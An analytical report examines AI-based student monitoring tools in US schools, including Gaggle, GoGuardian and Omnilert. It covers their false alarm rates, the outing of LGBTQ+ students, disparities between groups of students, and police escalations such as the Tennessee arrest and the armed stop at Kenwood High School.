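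In Owasso, Oklahoma, Gaggle sent close to 1,000 alerts in 2023–24. Of these, 281 were for suicide, 168 were for harassment, and more than half were for something else. School officials told reporters they believe the software has saved lives but don't track how well it works.

GoGuardian's Beacon produces similar mistakes. In Neosho, Missouri, an administrator came to work one day to find 26 alerts about students researching suicide for a class. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, also mentions flags for messages about hunting trips, research into the Ku Klux Klan and *The Importance of Being Earnest*. One alert concerned a poem a girl had written years before.

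Baltimore's school system received 786 Beacon alerts over several months in 2021. Clinicians responded 401 times, nine students went to an emergency room and 12 were referred to a crisis centre, according to Government Technology's *Baltimore schools monitoring student laptops for suicide risk*. Fewer than 3 percent of alerts therefore led to urgent care. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or more than 14 percent.

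Neither percentage measures precision, because a student in real danger may need only a conversation, and a doctor may hospitalize a student who turns out to have been safe.

The Pitch reports that Bark's free product has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 in New Franklin, Missouri, a district of about 400 students. That is at least 500 alerts per student. Staff could not have followed up most of these, and the word "alert" must include a great many trivial matches. Alert counts are also a poor way to rank the products, because one district's alerts may have passed human review while another's are raw output from the software.

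### What a "nonissue" is

When Lawrence officials called an alert a nonissue, the software may have misclassified the text, or it may have classified it correctly but flagged something that didn't matter or that adults already knew about.

Some alerts are wrong about the student. In Delaware, an elementary school pupil searched for "how to die", and GoGuardian's service phoned the school's counsellor, Meghan Feby. The child was looking for information and showed no sign of distress. Feby also received false alarms over song lyrics and a search related to anime, according to Stateline's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024).

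Gaggle correctly identified the cartoon pornography in Minneapolis, and a school may well want to know about it, but it doesn't put a child in the kind of danger that districts cite when they buy the software.

Other alerts are correct, but adults learn nothing new from them. In Minneapolis, Gaggle flagged the word "suicidal" in a document titled "mental health problems workbook". A counsellor or teacher probably handed out the workbook, and if so, probably knew what the student was writing about. In Lawrence, some of the first alerts concerned college essays in which students described past struggles. The students presumably expected adults to read these essays.

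The best evidence on how these cases divide comes from parents who use MMGuardian, a phone app that scans a child's messages, searches and social media and alerts the parent to a possible suicide risk. In the study cited earlier for its prevalence figures, Burke and colleagues surveyed parents who had recently received such an alert. Of the 290 who completed most of the survey, 73 weren't concerned at all after reading the alert. Another 148 were concerned but already knew that their child might be at risk. The remaining 69, about a quarter, were concerned and said they hadn't known of the risk before.

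Parents probably dismiss a larger share of alerts than these numbers suggest, because the researchers tried to screen out unconcerned parents before the survey. Parents can also be wrong, by dismissing a real warning or worrying about a joke. MMGuardian deliberately makes its alerts very sensitive, so a school product with human reviewers may be wrong less often. Even so, counting only "correct" alerts overstates how often adults learn something they needed to know. An alert about a known risk can still be useful if the child's condition has suddenly worsened.

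Some alerts that look like mistakes are correct under the vendor's own definitions. *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* (Budington), a published records request, includes the definitions used in the Lawrence district. Gaggle's lesser category, "questionable content", covers material that gives cause for concern without an immediate threat, and explicitly includes "graphic, violent, or sexual stories". By that definition, Gaggle was correct to flag the Vancouver sophomore's mildly violent short story if the scene was violent enough. But the student was in no danger, so the alert was a false alarm in the sense that matters to a family.

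A school's standard of success can also affect which alerts it counts as failures. On December 1, 2023, Free State High School in Lawrence locked down briefly after Gaggle detected threatening language in a student's email account. Officials determined that nobody had made a threat, but the district announced that its safety system had "worked as intended". This is defensible if the purpose was to make adults check, though it is hard to think of an alert that would fail by that standard.

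Colorado's Safe2Tell, a tip line where people report worries about students, shows how much a definition can affect the numbers. Safe2Tell (2024) classed 94.8 percent of the reports it received in 2023–24 as valid, meaning that the report required a response and the person reporting meant to protect or help someone. A sincere tip that requires a response counts as valid even if it turns out to be mistaken, so the 94.8 percent doesn't measure how often tips are right and can't be compared with the one-third figure for Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence.

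The share of Lawrence's alerts that were correct varies widely with the standard used. If the target is "questionable content", most may have been correct. The officials judged that a little over a third were. If only Gaggle's urgent category counts, 28 out of about 1,000 were correct, or roughly 3 percent.

Even those 28 may include mistakes. According to The Budget, administrators contacted students only if their files reached Gaggle's "red zone", which for images meant apparent child pornography or an imminent plan of inappropriate sexual activity. The photography class may therefore account for some of the nine urgent alerts Lawrence received in the first few weeks.

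### Why schools accept the false alarms

School staff who defend the software mostly point to the alerts that were right, rather than deny that it makes mistakes. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Within a month of the launch, the superintendent, Anthony Lewis, said that some alerts had probably saved students' lives. Matlock recalls a suicide note that Gaggle found in the middle of the night. Matlock phoned the parents, who knew that their child was struggling but not how seriously.

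Tracy Clements, a counsellor in Neosho, at first dismissed the software as a toy. Within weeks of its arrival, Clements got an alert that a student had searched for the lethal dose of a medicine. Nobody answered the phone, so Clements drove to the student's home and saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table.

It would be strange to tell Clements that the alert wasn't worth some false alarms about homework. The arithmetic partly supports the schools. Even at a precision of only 14 percent, a counsellor in the imaginary district who talks to the 116 flagged students reaches 16 of the 20 in acute danger. A counsellor who chose students at random would have to talk to 8,000 to expect to find 16. Whether that justifies 100 unnecessary conversations depends on what happens in them.

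Some staff, such as the Vancouver counsellor who welcomed the chance to meet new students, say that the unnecessary conversations are useful too. This is believable when the adult is a counsellor and the meeting is friendly. However, a counsellor could invite students they haven't met without the school reading anyone's private writing. The argument is also much less convincing for some false alarms than for others. In Lawrence, a security guard brought one of the photography students to the office, and she had to explain every picture in detail. She said afterwards that it had made her conscious of how administrators might react to her work.

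False alarms also take time that counsellors could spend with students who have asked for help. Talmage Clubbs, Neosho's director of counselling, spent about a quarter of his working hours sorting and answering alerts, and the other counsellors spent about a third of theirs. In Lawrence, alerts reached staff at night and on weekends, and some recipients had never heard of Gaggle. Lewis apologized to them publicly.

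A correct flag can also keep a student from reaching the adult they chose to tell. Student journalists in Lawrence tested Gaggle's software and found that when a student in crisis emailed a teacher and used the word "suicide", Gaggle diverted the message for review and then sent it to the school administration. The teacher never received the email, and the student didn't learn that it hadn't arrived.

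Districts can ask for fewer alerts, and Lawrence adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false ones before it switched to another company's software. But a higher threshold usually means missing more children at risk. In one large study that Spittal and colleagues discuss, the 5 percent of mental health patients with the highest risk scores accounted for 48 percent of the suicides over the next 90 days. A clinic that acted only on those scores would have missed the other 52 percent. The researchers could count those misses because they had death records for everyone, but a school that raises its threshold has no comparable record to check.

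## Which students are flagged and exposed

The error rates given so far are averages over all students, which can hide a much heavier burden on one group. A rule or tool has a disparate impact when it burdens one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Monitoring can have this effect if the software reads more of what some students write, if it misreads some students more often, or if adults respond more harshly to some students over the same alert.

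Fifteen education, technology and civil rights groups wrote to the US Department of Education's civil rights office in August 2022, asking it to warn schools and monitoring companies against discrimination, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms of Student Online Activity* (2022). They released the letter alongside a new survey by CDT, the digital rights group whose surveys supply most of the available figures on how monitoring affects different groups of students.

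### What CDT's surveys measured

For *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022), CDT surveyed 860 high school students online and asked 400 of them about monitoring. Of those 400, 348 said their school monitored students. Thirteen percent of the 348 said that monitoring had outed them or an LGBTQ+ student they knew, meaning it had revealed the student's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent.

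CDT repeated the question with larger samples in *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023) and in *Out of Step* (2025), which reports answers from the summer of 2024.

| Survey year | Students at monitored schools | All students reporting an outing | LGBTQ+ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 348 | 13% | 29% | not reported |
| 2023 | 849 | 19% | 29% | 16% |
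| 2024 | 1,129 | 12% | 18% | 10% |

These percentages don't show how many students have been outed by monitoring. Students reported on themselves or another student at their school, so one outing at a school of 1,500 could produce hundreds of yes answers if word got around. LGBTQ+ students probably know more LGBTQ+ classmates than other students do, so they would hear about more outings.

The 2022 figure for LGBTQ+ students is also very imprecise. It comes from 78 people, about 23 of whom said yes, and sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 19 to 39 percent. In 2024, CDT recruited extra LGBTQ+ and Black students. That year's figure of 18 percent is the better one to rely on because it comes from 296 LGBTQ+ students and has a range of roughly 14 to 22 percent.

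It's hard to say whether outing has become rarer, because the wording of the survey question changed slightly after 2022 and the question didn't specify a period. The share of teachers who knew of an outing also fell, from 13 percent in 2023 to 7 percent in 2024. For *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 1,030 high school students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents on behalf of CDT in the summer of 2025. They list outing among the harms that persist and say it has not become more common since the 2023–24 school year, but their chapter on monitoring gives no percentage for it.

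The surveys can't show that safety alerts caused the outings either. CDT counts live screen viewing as monitoring, so some outings may have happened because a teacher saw a student's screen during a lesson. Students may also not know how an adult found out.

Students with disabilities also report more outing. In 2023, 27 percent of students with a formal plan for special education or disability accommodations knew of a case, compared with 12 percent of other students. The figures were closer in 2024, at 17 and 9 percent. Part of the gap may reflect how these students answer surveys, or how closely they deal with school staff, because in 2023 they said yes more often to many unrelated questions. For example, 58 percent said their school had asked for their input on its use of technology, compared with 22 percent of other students.

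### Who is monitored most

In CDT's 2021 survey, reported by THE Journal, 71 percent of teachers said their school monitored school-issued devices, but only 16 percent said it monitored students' own devices. A student with a laptop at home can use it to look up something private, but a student whose only computer belongs to the school must often choose between searching under surveillance and not searching. CDT says that students in poverty, Black students and Hispanic students rely more heavily on school devices, and concludes that they face more surveillance and more of the resulting harms.

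The conclusion is reasonable, but owning a laptop protects a student less than the 2021 figures suggest. In 2023, 40 percent of teachers told CDT that their school monitored personal devices. Some meant monitoring over the school's internet connection, and some meant monitoring whenever a student logs in to a school account. The rise since 2021 may partly reflect a change in the question, and in 2025 the figure was 29 percent among teachers whose schools monitor students. But monitoring is often tied to the school account, so to avoid it a student needs a private account as well as a private laptop, and has to remember to switch accounts.

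Poorer students may be less likely to escape monitoring by owning a device. In 2023, 46 percent of teachers at Title I schools, which receive federal money because many of their students come from low-income families, said their school monitored personal devices, compared with 30 percent of teachers at other schools.

Private material can also reach a school computer from a student's phone. Seven in ten students in the 2023 survey had charged a phone from a school device, and about half of those said photos, contacts or other data had started to copy across automatically. Black and Hispanic students were more likely to have done this charging (79 and 77 percent) than white students (69 percent). The survey doesn't show how often monitoring software then scanned the copied files.

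Students seem to face more consequences where monitoring is wider. Laird and colleagues found that students whose schools monitor personal devices were more likely to know of someone the police had contacted, or who had got in trouble for how they reacted when an adult confronted them. These schools may be stricter in general. The comparison is between schools, so it can't show whether a student who has only a school laptop fares worse than a classmate with a private one.

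### Outing in the district records

The documents that Vancouver, Washington, accidentally released provide more direct evidence. The Hechinger Report found at least six students whom the alerts potentially outed to school officials. They had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with gender dysphoria, the distress a person can feel when their gender identity doesn't match their sex. One alert in the district was about an online diary in which a gay teenager wrote about having homophobic parents and wanting to be themselves.

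Six students is few compared with the nearly 2,200 in Vancouver who had an alert within a year. Six is a minimum, since many students' sexuality wouldn't be apparent from a screenshot, but it may include students whose teachers already knew. The low count doesn't contradict CDT's much higher percentages, because many students can hear about a few outings in their district.

The records release then exposed the students a second time. Gaggle's screenshots had no password protection, so anyone with a link could open them. Gaggle says links have to work without a login at first so staff can respond quickly to an alert on their phones at night. After the release, it began requiring a login once 72 hours had passed.

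Durham Public Schools in North Carolina began a pilot of Gaggle in 2021, and most staff who answered the district's surveys found the software helpful. But an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Glenn Thompson, then a high school senior, told the board about another case. A teacher had promised a student confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, and Gaggle alerted school officials to what the student disclosed. According to Thompson, nobody in the class, including the teacher, knew about the pilot. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023 because it decided the software wasn't worth the risk of outing students or damaging their relationships with adults.

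The self-harm alert in Durham may well have been correct. Better detection wouldn't have kept the student from being outed, because students often explain why they are in despair in the same paragraph where they express it. Staff could tell a family that their child is at risk without passing on the text, but they would first have to notice that the text could out the student, possibly while reading it late at night on a phone.

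Parents and students disagree about what a school should do if monitoring suggests that a student may be LGBTQ+. In CDT's 2022 survey, 53 percent of students and 39 percent of parents thought the school should tell nobody. Only 11 percent of students wanted it to tell the student's parents, compared with 26 percent of parents. Among LGBTQ+ students, 70 percent wanted the information kept private.

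School policies on related questions conflict too. In 2024, 23 percent of teachers told CDT that their school required staff to notify parents when a student asked to use a different name or pronouns, while 25 percent said their school forbade staff to tell parents about such a request unless the student agreed. These rules cover requests from students, not discoveries by software, but they suggest that the same diary entry could lead to a call home at one school and not at another.

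Monitoring may also help LGBTQ+ students more than others, since they are more likely to have suicidal thoughts. In 2022, 46 percent of them said that monitoring had led an adult to contact them or someone they knew about their mental health, compared with 30 percent of other students. That contact could be worth the loss of privacy for a student in danger whose family is supportive, but the response could create a new danger if the family is hostile, and the software cannot reliably identify which kind of family a student has.

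### Words that software misreads

Monitoring companies once treated some words for sexual orientation as warning signs in themselves. Gaggle's list included "gay" and "lesbian", and the company defended flagging them as a way to find bullying. In January 2023, The 74 reported that Gaggle had stopped flagging such words. A spokesperson attributed the change to greater acceptance of LGBTQ young people, not to criticism of the product.

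Both sides of the dispute had a point. "Gay" is a common insult, and a school that wants to stop homophobic bullying has a reason to look for it. But students also use the word to describe themselves, ask for advice or write about history. A keyword list can't distinguish these uses from insults, so it flags the students it is meant to protect along with the bullies.

Removing a word from a list doesn't guarantee that the software ignores it. If a classifier learned from examples of bullying or self-harm that often contain "gay" or "trans", it may give a higher score to other text with those words. The alerts in Vancouver may show how little a shorter list can achieve. The district's published alert figures start in October 2023, so the potential outings there probably happened after Gaggle's change. A student who writes about both gender and self-harm can still trigger an alert by mentioning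 self-harm.

Students who write in a dialect or a second language could face similar errors. A model that has seen few examples of the slang used by one group of teenagers may flag an ordinary phrase as a threat, and a reviewer who has never heard the phrase may make the same mistake.

The documented evidence concerns a related kind of tool, detectors of AI-written text. Laird and colleagues cite Stanford University research showing that these detectors are biased against people whose first language isn't English. In 2024, 37 percent of teachers told CDT that their school used activity monitoring to check whether students had cheated with AI, so this bias could already affect monitored students. It is unknown whether suicide and violence alerts have the same problem, because vendors don't publish false alarm rates for each group.

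### Different responses to the same alert

Even if software flagged every group equally accurately, staff could still treat flagged students differently depending on their group. Measuring this would require comparing what happened to students whose alerts contained similar text. CDT's surveys don't allow that comparison, but they show which groups report more trouble.

LGBTQ+ students consistently report more trouble from monitoring than other students do. In 2024, 65 percent of those at monitored schools said that they or another student had got in trouble for something monitoring had found or for how they reacted when an adult confronted them about it, as did 53 percent of other students. LGBTQ+ students also have less confidence in how schools respond. In the 2023 survey, 36 percent agreed that their school handled alerts fairly and consistently, compared with 55 percent of other students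 and 68 percent of teachers.

Some students are punished for how they react when confronted, an offence that wouldn't exist without the confrontation. A false alarm could therefore lead to a punishment that looks justified. In 2024, 33 percent of students with disability plans said they or another student had been punished for such a reaction, compared with 27 percent of students without plans. Some disabilities affect how a student handles sudden accusations, which might explain part of the gap, although the survey didn't ask about the type of disability.

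The survey evidence on race is weaker. In 2022, 55 percent of Hispanic students, 48 percent of Black students and 41 percent of white students said monitoring had got them or someone they knew in trouble. Only the difference between Hispanic and white students was statistically significant. CDT found no significant racial differences that year in contact with the police or contact about mental health. Its 2023 and 2024 breakdowns of the consequences of monitoring mention no racial gap, even though the 2024 sample included extra Black students.

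This doesn't show that schools respond equally. Students of different races at the same school may be reporting the same incidents, which would hide a difference in who gets punished. Schools also differ in how they respond. In 2023, teachers at Title I schools were about twice as likely as other teachers to say that alerts outside school hours went to the police or another public safety agency (46 percent versus 24 percent).

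### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Error rates by race are available for Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts whether middle school students will graduate from high school on time. It uses data such as attendance, test scores, discipline, family income and race, but not students' writing. The state eventually learns who graduated, so it can count both false alarms and misses, which no school can do for suicide alerts.

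*False Alarm*, a 2023 investigation by the news site The Markup, drew on the state's own analysis of the system. Nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student wouldn't graduate on time were wrong. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Teachers who believed the labels would therefore have wrongly lowered their expectations of Black students far more often than of white students.

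In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied nearly a decade of the system's data and found that the system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. An accurate ranking can still produce many false alarms, because even the high-risk students usually graduate.

It is much less certain that the predictions helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues estimate that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently using data on schools and districts, without scoring individual students. This would avoid individually labeling a Black student in a well-performing school "high risk."

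### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Accuracy can be measured in several ways. When base rates differ between groups, a system generally can't be equally accurate for every group on all of these measures at once, even though that is a natural thing to demand.

Suppose a school has two groups of 1,000 students. In Group A, 10 percent of the students are in danger, and in Group B, 5 percent are. In each group, the software finds 80 percent of the students in danger, and half of its alerts are correct. A counsellor can therefore trust an alert equally for a student in either group.

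In Group A, the software correctly flags 80 of the 100 students in danger. Since half of the alerts are wrong, it must also flag 80 of the 900 safe students, a false positive rate of 8.9 percent. In Group B, it correctly flags 40 of the 50 students in danger and wrongly flags 40 of the 950 safe ones, a rate of 4.2 percent. A safe student in Group A is thus more than twice as likely to face a false alarm. The general relationship is:

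false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

If precision and sensitivity are the same for both groups, only the last part of the formula can differ, and it rises with the base rate. The school could require equal false positive rates instead, but then precision or sensitivity has to differ. The table shows what happens if Group B's results stay the same and the school lowers Group A's false positive rate to 4.2 percent.

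| What is equal in both groups | Group A: correct flags | Group A: false alarms | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and sensitivity | 80 | 80 | Safe students in Group A face twice the risk of a false alarm |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 80 | 38 | 68% of alerts are correct in Group A, but only 50% in Group B |
| Precision and false positive rate | 38 | 38 | The software misses 62% of students in danger in Group A, but only 20% in Group B |

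The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the software makes no mistakes. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) credit the general result to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and stress that choosing between the measures is a social and political decision. In a school, the best choice depends on what follows an alert. If a false alarm leads to a short talk with a kind counsellor, missing 62 percent of the students in danger is much worse than 80 unnecessary talks. But a higher false positive rate for one group is a serious injustice if a false alarm brings a police officer to the door.

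This arithmetic applies to LGBTQ+ students, who are in the position of Group A because they have a higher rate of suicidal thoughts. Even software that interpreted their writing correctly could give them more false alarms than their classmates if its precision and sensitivity were the same for everyone. For the same reason, a gap in false alarms, such as Wisconsin's, doesn't by itself prove that a model misreads one group, though the students wrongly labelled are still harmed. On-time graduation rates in Wisconsin differ widely by race, which would create some gap even if the labels were equally reliable for all students.

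Even if error rates were equal across groups, a system could still harm students. Madaio and colleagues argue that comparing a model's performance across groups leaves out whether its goal is desirable and what harm it does when it works as designed. Outing is an example of such harm, since a correct alert can out a student as easily as a false one.

They also point out that measuring unfairness usually requires data on who belongs to which group, and that collecting this data can threaten the privacy of the people it is meant to protect. Schools already record race, but to calculate false alarm rates by sexual orientation, a district would need to know which of its students are gay. An anonymous survey could ask students about their orientation and their alerts without creating a list of names, but students would have to know that an alert had been sent.

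## What happens when an alert reaches the police

Escalation means passing an alert to someone with more power over the student, and the police have the most. A counsellor can often end a false alarm with an apology, but the police can search the student, arrest them or take them to a hospital against their will, which an apology doesn't undo.

An alert can reach the police in five ways, and the person who could stop it differs each time.

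| How the police hear of it | Who can stop it first |
|---|---|
| The school forwards an alert | The counsellor or administrator who reads it |
| The police receive alerts directly after school hours | The vendor's reviewers, if the school has that service; otherwise nobody |
| The vendor asks the police to check on a student | The vendor's reviewers, or a school contact who answers the phone |
| A social media platform reports a user | The platform's own staff, if any of them read the post |
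| A camera system detects a possible weapon | The staff who review the image, provided nobody else calls the police |

*Survey reveals extent that cops surveil students online* (Keierleber, 2022) reports that school officials in Wichita Falls, Cincinnati and Miami have described on Gaggle's website how they contacted the police over alerts. An official who forwards an alert may at least know the student and can ask a teacher about the text.

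That safeguard is weaker when the police receive alerts directly. In Baltimore City, counsellors, principals and school police officers all received GoGuardian alerts during the school day. At night, on weekends and on holidays, the school police alone were responsible for them. Officers went to students' homes to check on them, and several visits ended with a student going to hospital for emergency mental health care. The district told Keierleber that it doesn't use GoGuardian simply to prompt a police response, but after hours it was the school police who decided whether an alert needed one.

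Vendors say they rarely call the police. Gaggle calls them only when it can't reach the school and a child seems to be in immediate danger, and Securly calls them when a school asks it to. Bark told US senators that it has few options besides calling the police if it finds a student in crisis and no administrator answers. It also admitted that many officers have no training for such a crisis, and that a police visit can harm a student and their family even if the officer is well trained. A school can prevent many of these calls by having someone answer the phone at night.

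Schools have no such control over social media companies. Lurye describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company told the FBI, and officers arrested the girl at school within hours. The account comes from a lawyer who represented her.

### How often the police become involved

In 2022, 44 percent of teachers said that monitoring had led the police to contact students, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey summary *Hidden Harms*. As with the outing figures from the same survey, many of these teachers may have been reporting the same case, and "contact" could mean anything from a friendly visit to an arrest.

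The same summary reports that 37 percent of teachers whose schools monitor students outside school hours said the police receive the after-hours alerts directly. A brief that the Center for Democracy & Technology published that November applies the 37 percent to all teachers whose schools use monitoring. If the summary is right, the share among all those teachers is lower.

CDT's 2023 figures on after-hours alerts are more recent, but they include other public safety agencies as well as the police, so they can't show whether direct police access has grown.

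In the 2022 survey, half of special education teachers knew of a student whom the police had contacted because of monitoring, compared with 37 percent of other teachers. Among LGBTQ+ students, 31 percent said that someone had contacted them or another student over a suspected crime, compared with 19 percent of other students. That question asked about "a police officer or other adult", so some of those adults may have been teachers, although CDT later described the result as contact with law enforcement.

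Gaggle itself called the police about 2,000 times in 2024–25, according to a rough estimate from the company's own figures. The estimate assumes that its rate of 0.41 percent held for the 482,203 incidents it reported that year. It leaves out every call that a school made after receiving an alert, and nobody publishes a national count of those.

### The arrest in Tennessee

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account, which Gaggle monitored. The friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", which she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The police arrested her the same morning.

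According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents weren't allowed to speak to her until the next day. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, says the girl spent the night in a jail cell. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. In August 2025, two years after the arrest, Lurye reported no ruling or settlement in the lawsuit.

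Mathis calls her daughter's comment "wrong" and "stupid" but says the context showed it wasn't a threat. That seems right, because the joke answered a taunt in the same conversation and mentioned no weapon or target at the school. The court took the words seriously enough to impose sanctions, but the sanctions aren't evidence that the girl planned to hurt anyone. Gaggle says a person reviews every alert, so a reviewer presumably could have read the teasing too.

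State law made it harder for the school to deal with the joke without involving the police. A law Tennessee passed earlier in 2023 requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. A principal could still decide that a comment wasn't a threat, or wasn't aimed at a school. But a principal who got this wrong would have broken the law and perhaps failed to prevent a shooting, whereas an unnecessary report would mostly harm the student. The district didn't respond to Lurye's questions, so it is unclear how far the law determined what happened at Fairview.

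Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended. He said it was meant to find early warning signs before a problem becomes a police matter, and he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". Gaggle didn't arrest the girl, and the school could have responded differently. But Patterson's defence depends on the school being free to keep an alert from the police. Where a law requires immediate reporting, a product that finds more possible threats will lead to more police reports, whatever its maker intends.

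### Involuntary examinations in Polk County

A student whom monitoring software flags as suicidal can also end up in police custody without having done anything wrong. Florida's Baker Act lets authorities require a mental health examination of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others, even if that person refuses. Polk County officers told the school board that their school safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years and that these had led to 72 Baker Act cases.

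That ratio isn't an error rate, because the 72 cases leave out suicidal students who agreed to see a doctor, and other alerts may have correctly identified a threat of violence or a student suffering abuse. An examination also doesn't prove that an alert was right. The authorities order one because they suspect a risk, and that suspicion may come largely from the alert itself.

The number of alerts is also suspiciously small. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so 500 alerts in four years is about one a year for every 800 students. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's alerts involved about one in ten students within a year. Polk's safety program probably received only the more serious alerts, while school staff handled the rest or never got them. If so, the 72 cases are a share of the alerts that reached the program, not of all the alerts Gaggle sent to the district.

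Calculating precision would require knowing what each examination concluded and what happened to the other students. Without that information, the true figure could be anywhere from well below 14 percent to close to 100 percent.

The 72 cases show how often the strongest response, an involuntary examination, followed. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging, not as help. Even a frightening examination may be far better than no response for a child who was about to attempt suicide, but it could be the worst experience of the year for a child who had written a dark joke.

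### A visit at night in Neosho

Neosho, Missouri, has had both kinds of alert. Tracy Clements, the counsellor who found pills on a student's kitchen table, drove to the home because nobody answered the phone. If the alert had come at night and no counsellor had been available, a police officer might have been the only person able to go. The Pitch reports that districts often rely on local police to check on students after hours. Tim Lewis, who heads the Neosho school district's police force, believes the software helps students get the services they need to stay in school.

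The New York Times investigation that Reason summarised describes how police came to a girl's home at night because GoGuardian's software had flagged a poem she had written years earlier. However dark it was, a poem that old was very poor evidence that she was in danger that night, so the alert was almost certainly a false alarm.

The software may have correctly identified the poem as being about suicide. GoGuardian's model analyses the text on a page, so it could flag an old document when a student reopens it. A reviewer who checked when the girl wrote the poem would have had good reason to phone her parents first, or to wait until morning.

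The police sometimes need to visit at night. If a student has just searched for a lethal dose and no adult answers the phone, waiting could be fatal. But the alert about the poem called for a different response, and an officer who knows only that the software has detected a suicide risk can't tell which kind of alert it is.

### The armed stop at Kenwood High School

Omnilert Gun Detect, used in Baltimore County, Maryland, scans images from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. The county's school district, which is separate from Baltimore City's, introduced it in 2023 and has a three-year contract worth $2.6 million. On October 20, 2025, the system raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos and was waiting with teammates outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

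Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police, gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two district safety officials and a police department employee who works with schools review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
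- 7:23: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Human reviewers found the mistake within two minutes, but armed officers still arrived 17 minutes after that. The officers approached the students with guns drawn and handcuffed them, as body camera footage shows, but found no gun.

Under the district's rules, only its safety department could confirm or cancel an alert, and principals received alerts "for awareness". According to The Baltimore Banner, a district spokesperson first said that the principal, Kate Smith, had followed protocol by contacting the school officer, but later corrected this. If the spokesperson was unsure of the procedure, a principal who had to follow it in an apparent emergency may have been unsure too.

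Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Smith could have missed the cancellation because of how she viewed the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported. She had opened it from a text message, watched the video and zoomed in on the student's hand. On a phone, that could hide the second message, which said staff had cancelled the alert. Smith told investigators that she had also tried to reach safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

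The district said it had trained administrators in person before it switched the system on, but it gave investigators no attendance records, so they couldn't confirm this.

#### What the lawsuit alleges

On November 17, 2026, four current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. In *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, blames a chain of human failures as well as the software. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

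According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the complaint alleges that at least six police cars arrived with lights flashing and that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. It says officers ordered all four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer allegedly explained, "It's the Omnilert." Another allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

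Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) summarises further allegations from the Guardian's report on the complaint. Omnilert's software allegedly identified the object as a gun with 90 percent confidence, and the company's reviewers allegedly looked at the image and forwarded it anyway. The complaint also alleges that Smith opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, sent a screenshot of it to the school officer, and later texted other administrators, "It was a bag of chips", with laughing emojis.

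The students want damages and a court order barring the use of Omnilert or similar systems in the county's schools until the district and the police have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. According to the complaint, the system is still running at Kenwood.

#### The replies

Omnilert apologised to the students after they sued and said that what happened "should not have happened". In a statement carried by WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), it also defended the design, saying the system sends anything that could be a gun to trained people because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. School staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, and "everyone who received it was notified".

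The district said it couldn't comment on the litigation. In 2025, it had said that it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. ArcaMax reported that county police supported the responding officers and said the principal had contacted the school officer after the cancellation.

Omnilert's defence is partly convincing, because the district's reviewers did what a human check is supposed to do. But sending a cancellation to someone's phone doesn't ensure they read it, and the company's statement covers only the people who received the original alert. The officers who drew their guns were responding to a call from the school officer and, according to the complaint, hadn't seen the cancellation.

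A system that tends to flag anything suspicious can still miss a real gun. An Omnilert system failed to detect the weapon used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert.

#### What the investigation settled

Omnilert and the inspector general disagree about what caused the false alarm. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general said the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object, and hadn't mistaken the bag itself for a threat. If the inspector general is right, training the software to recognise snack bags wouldn't prevent similar false alarms.

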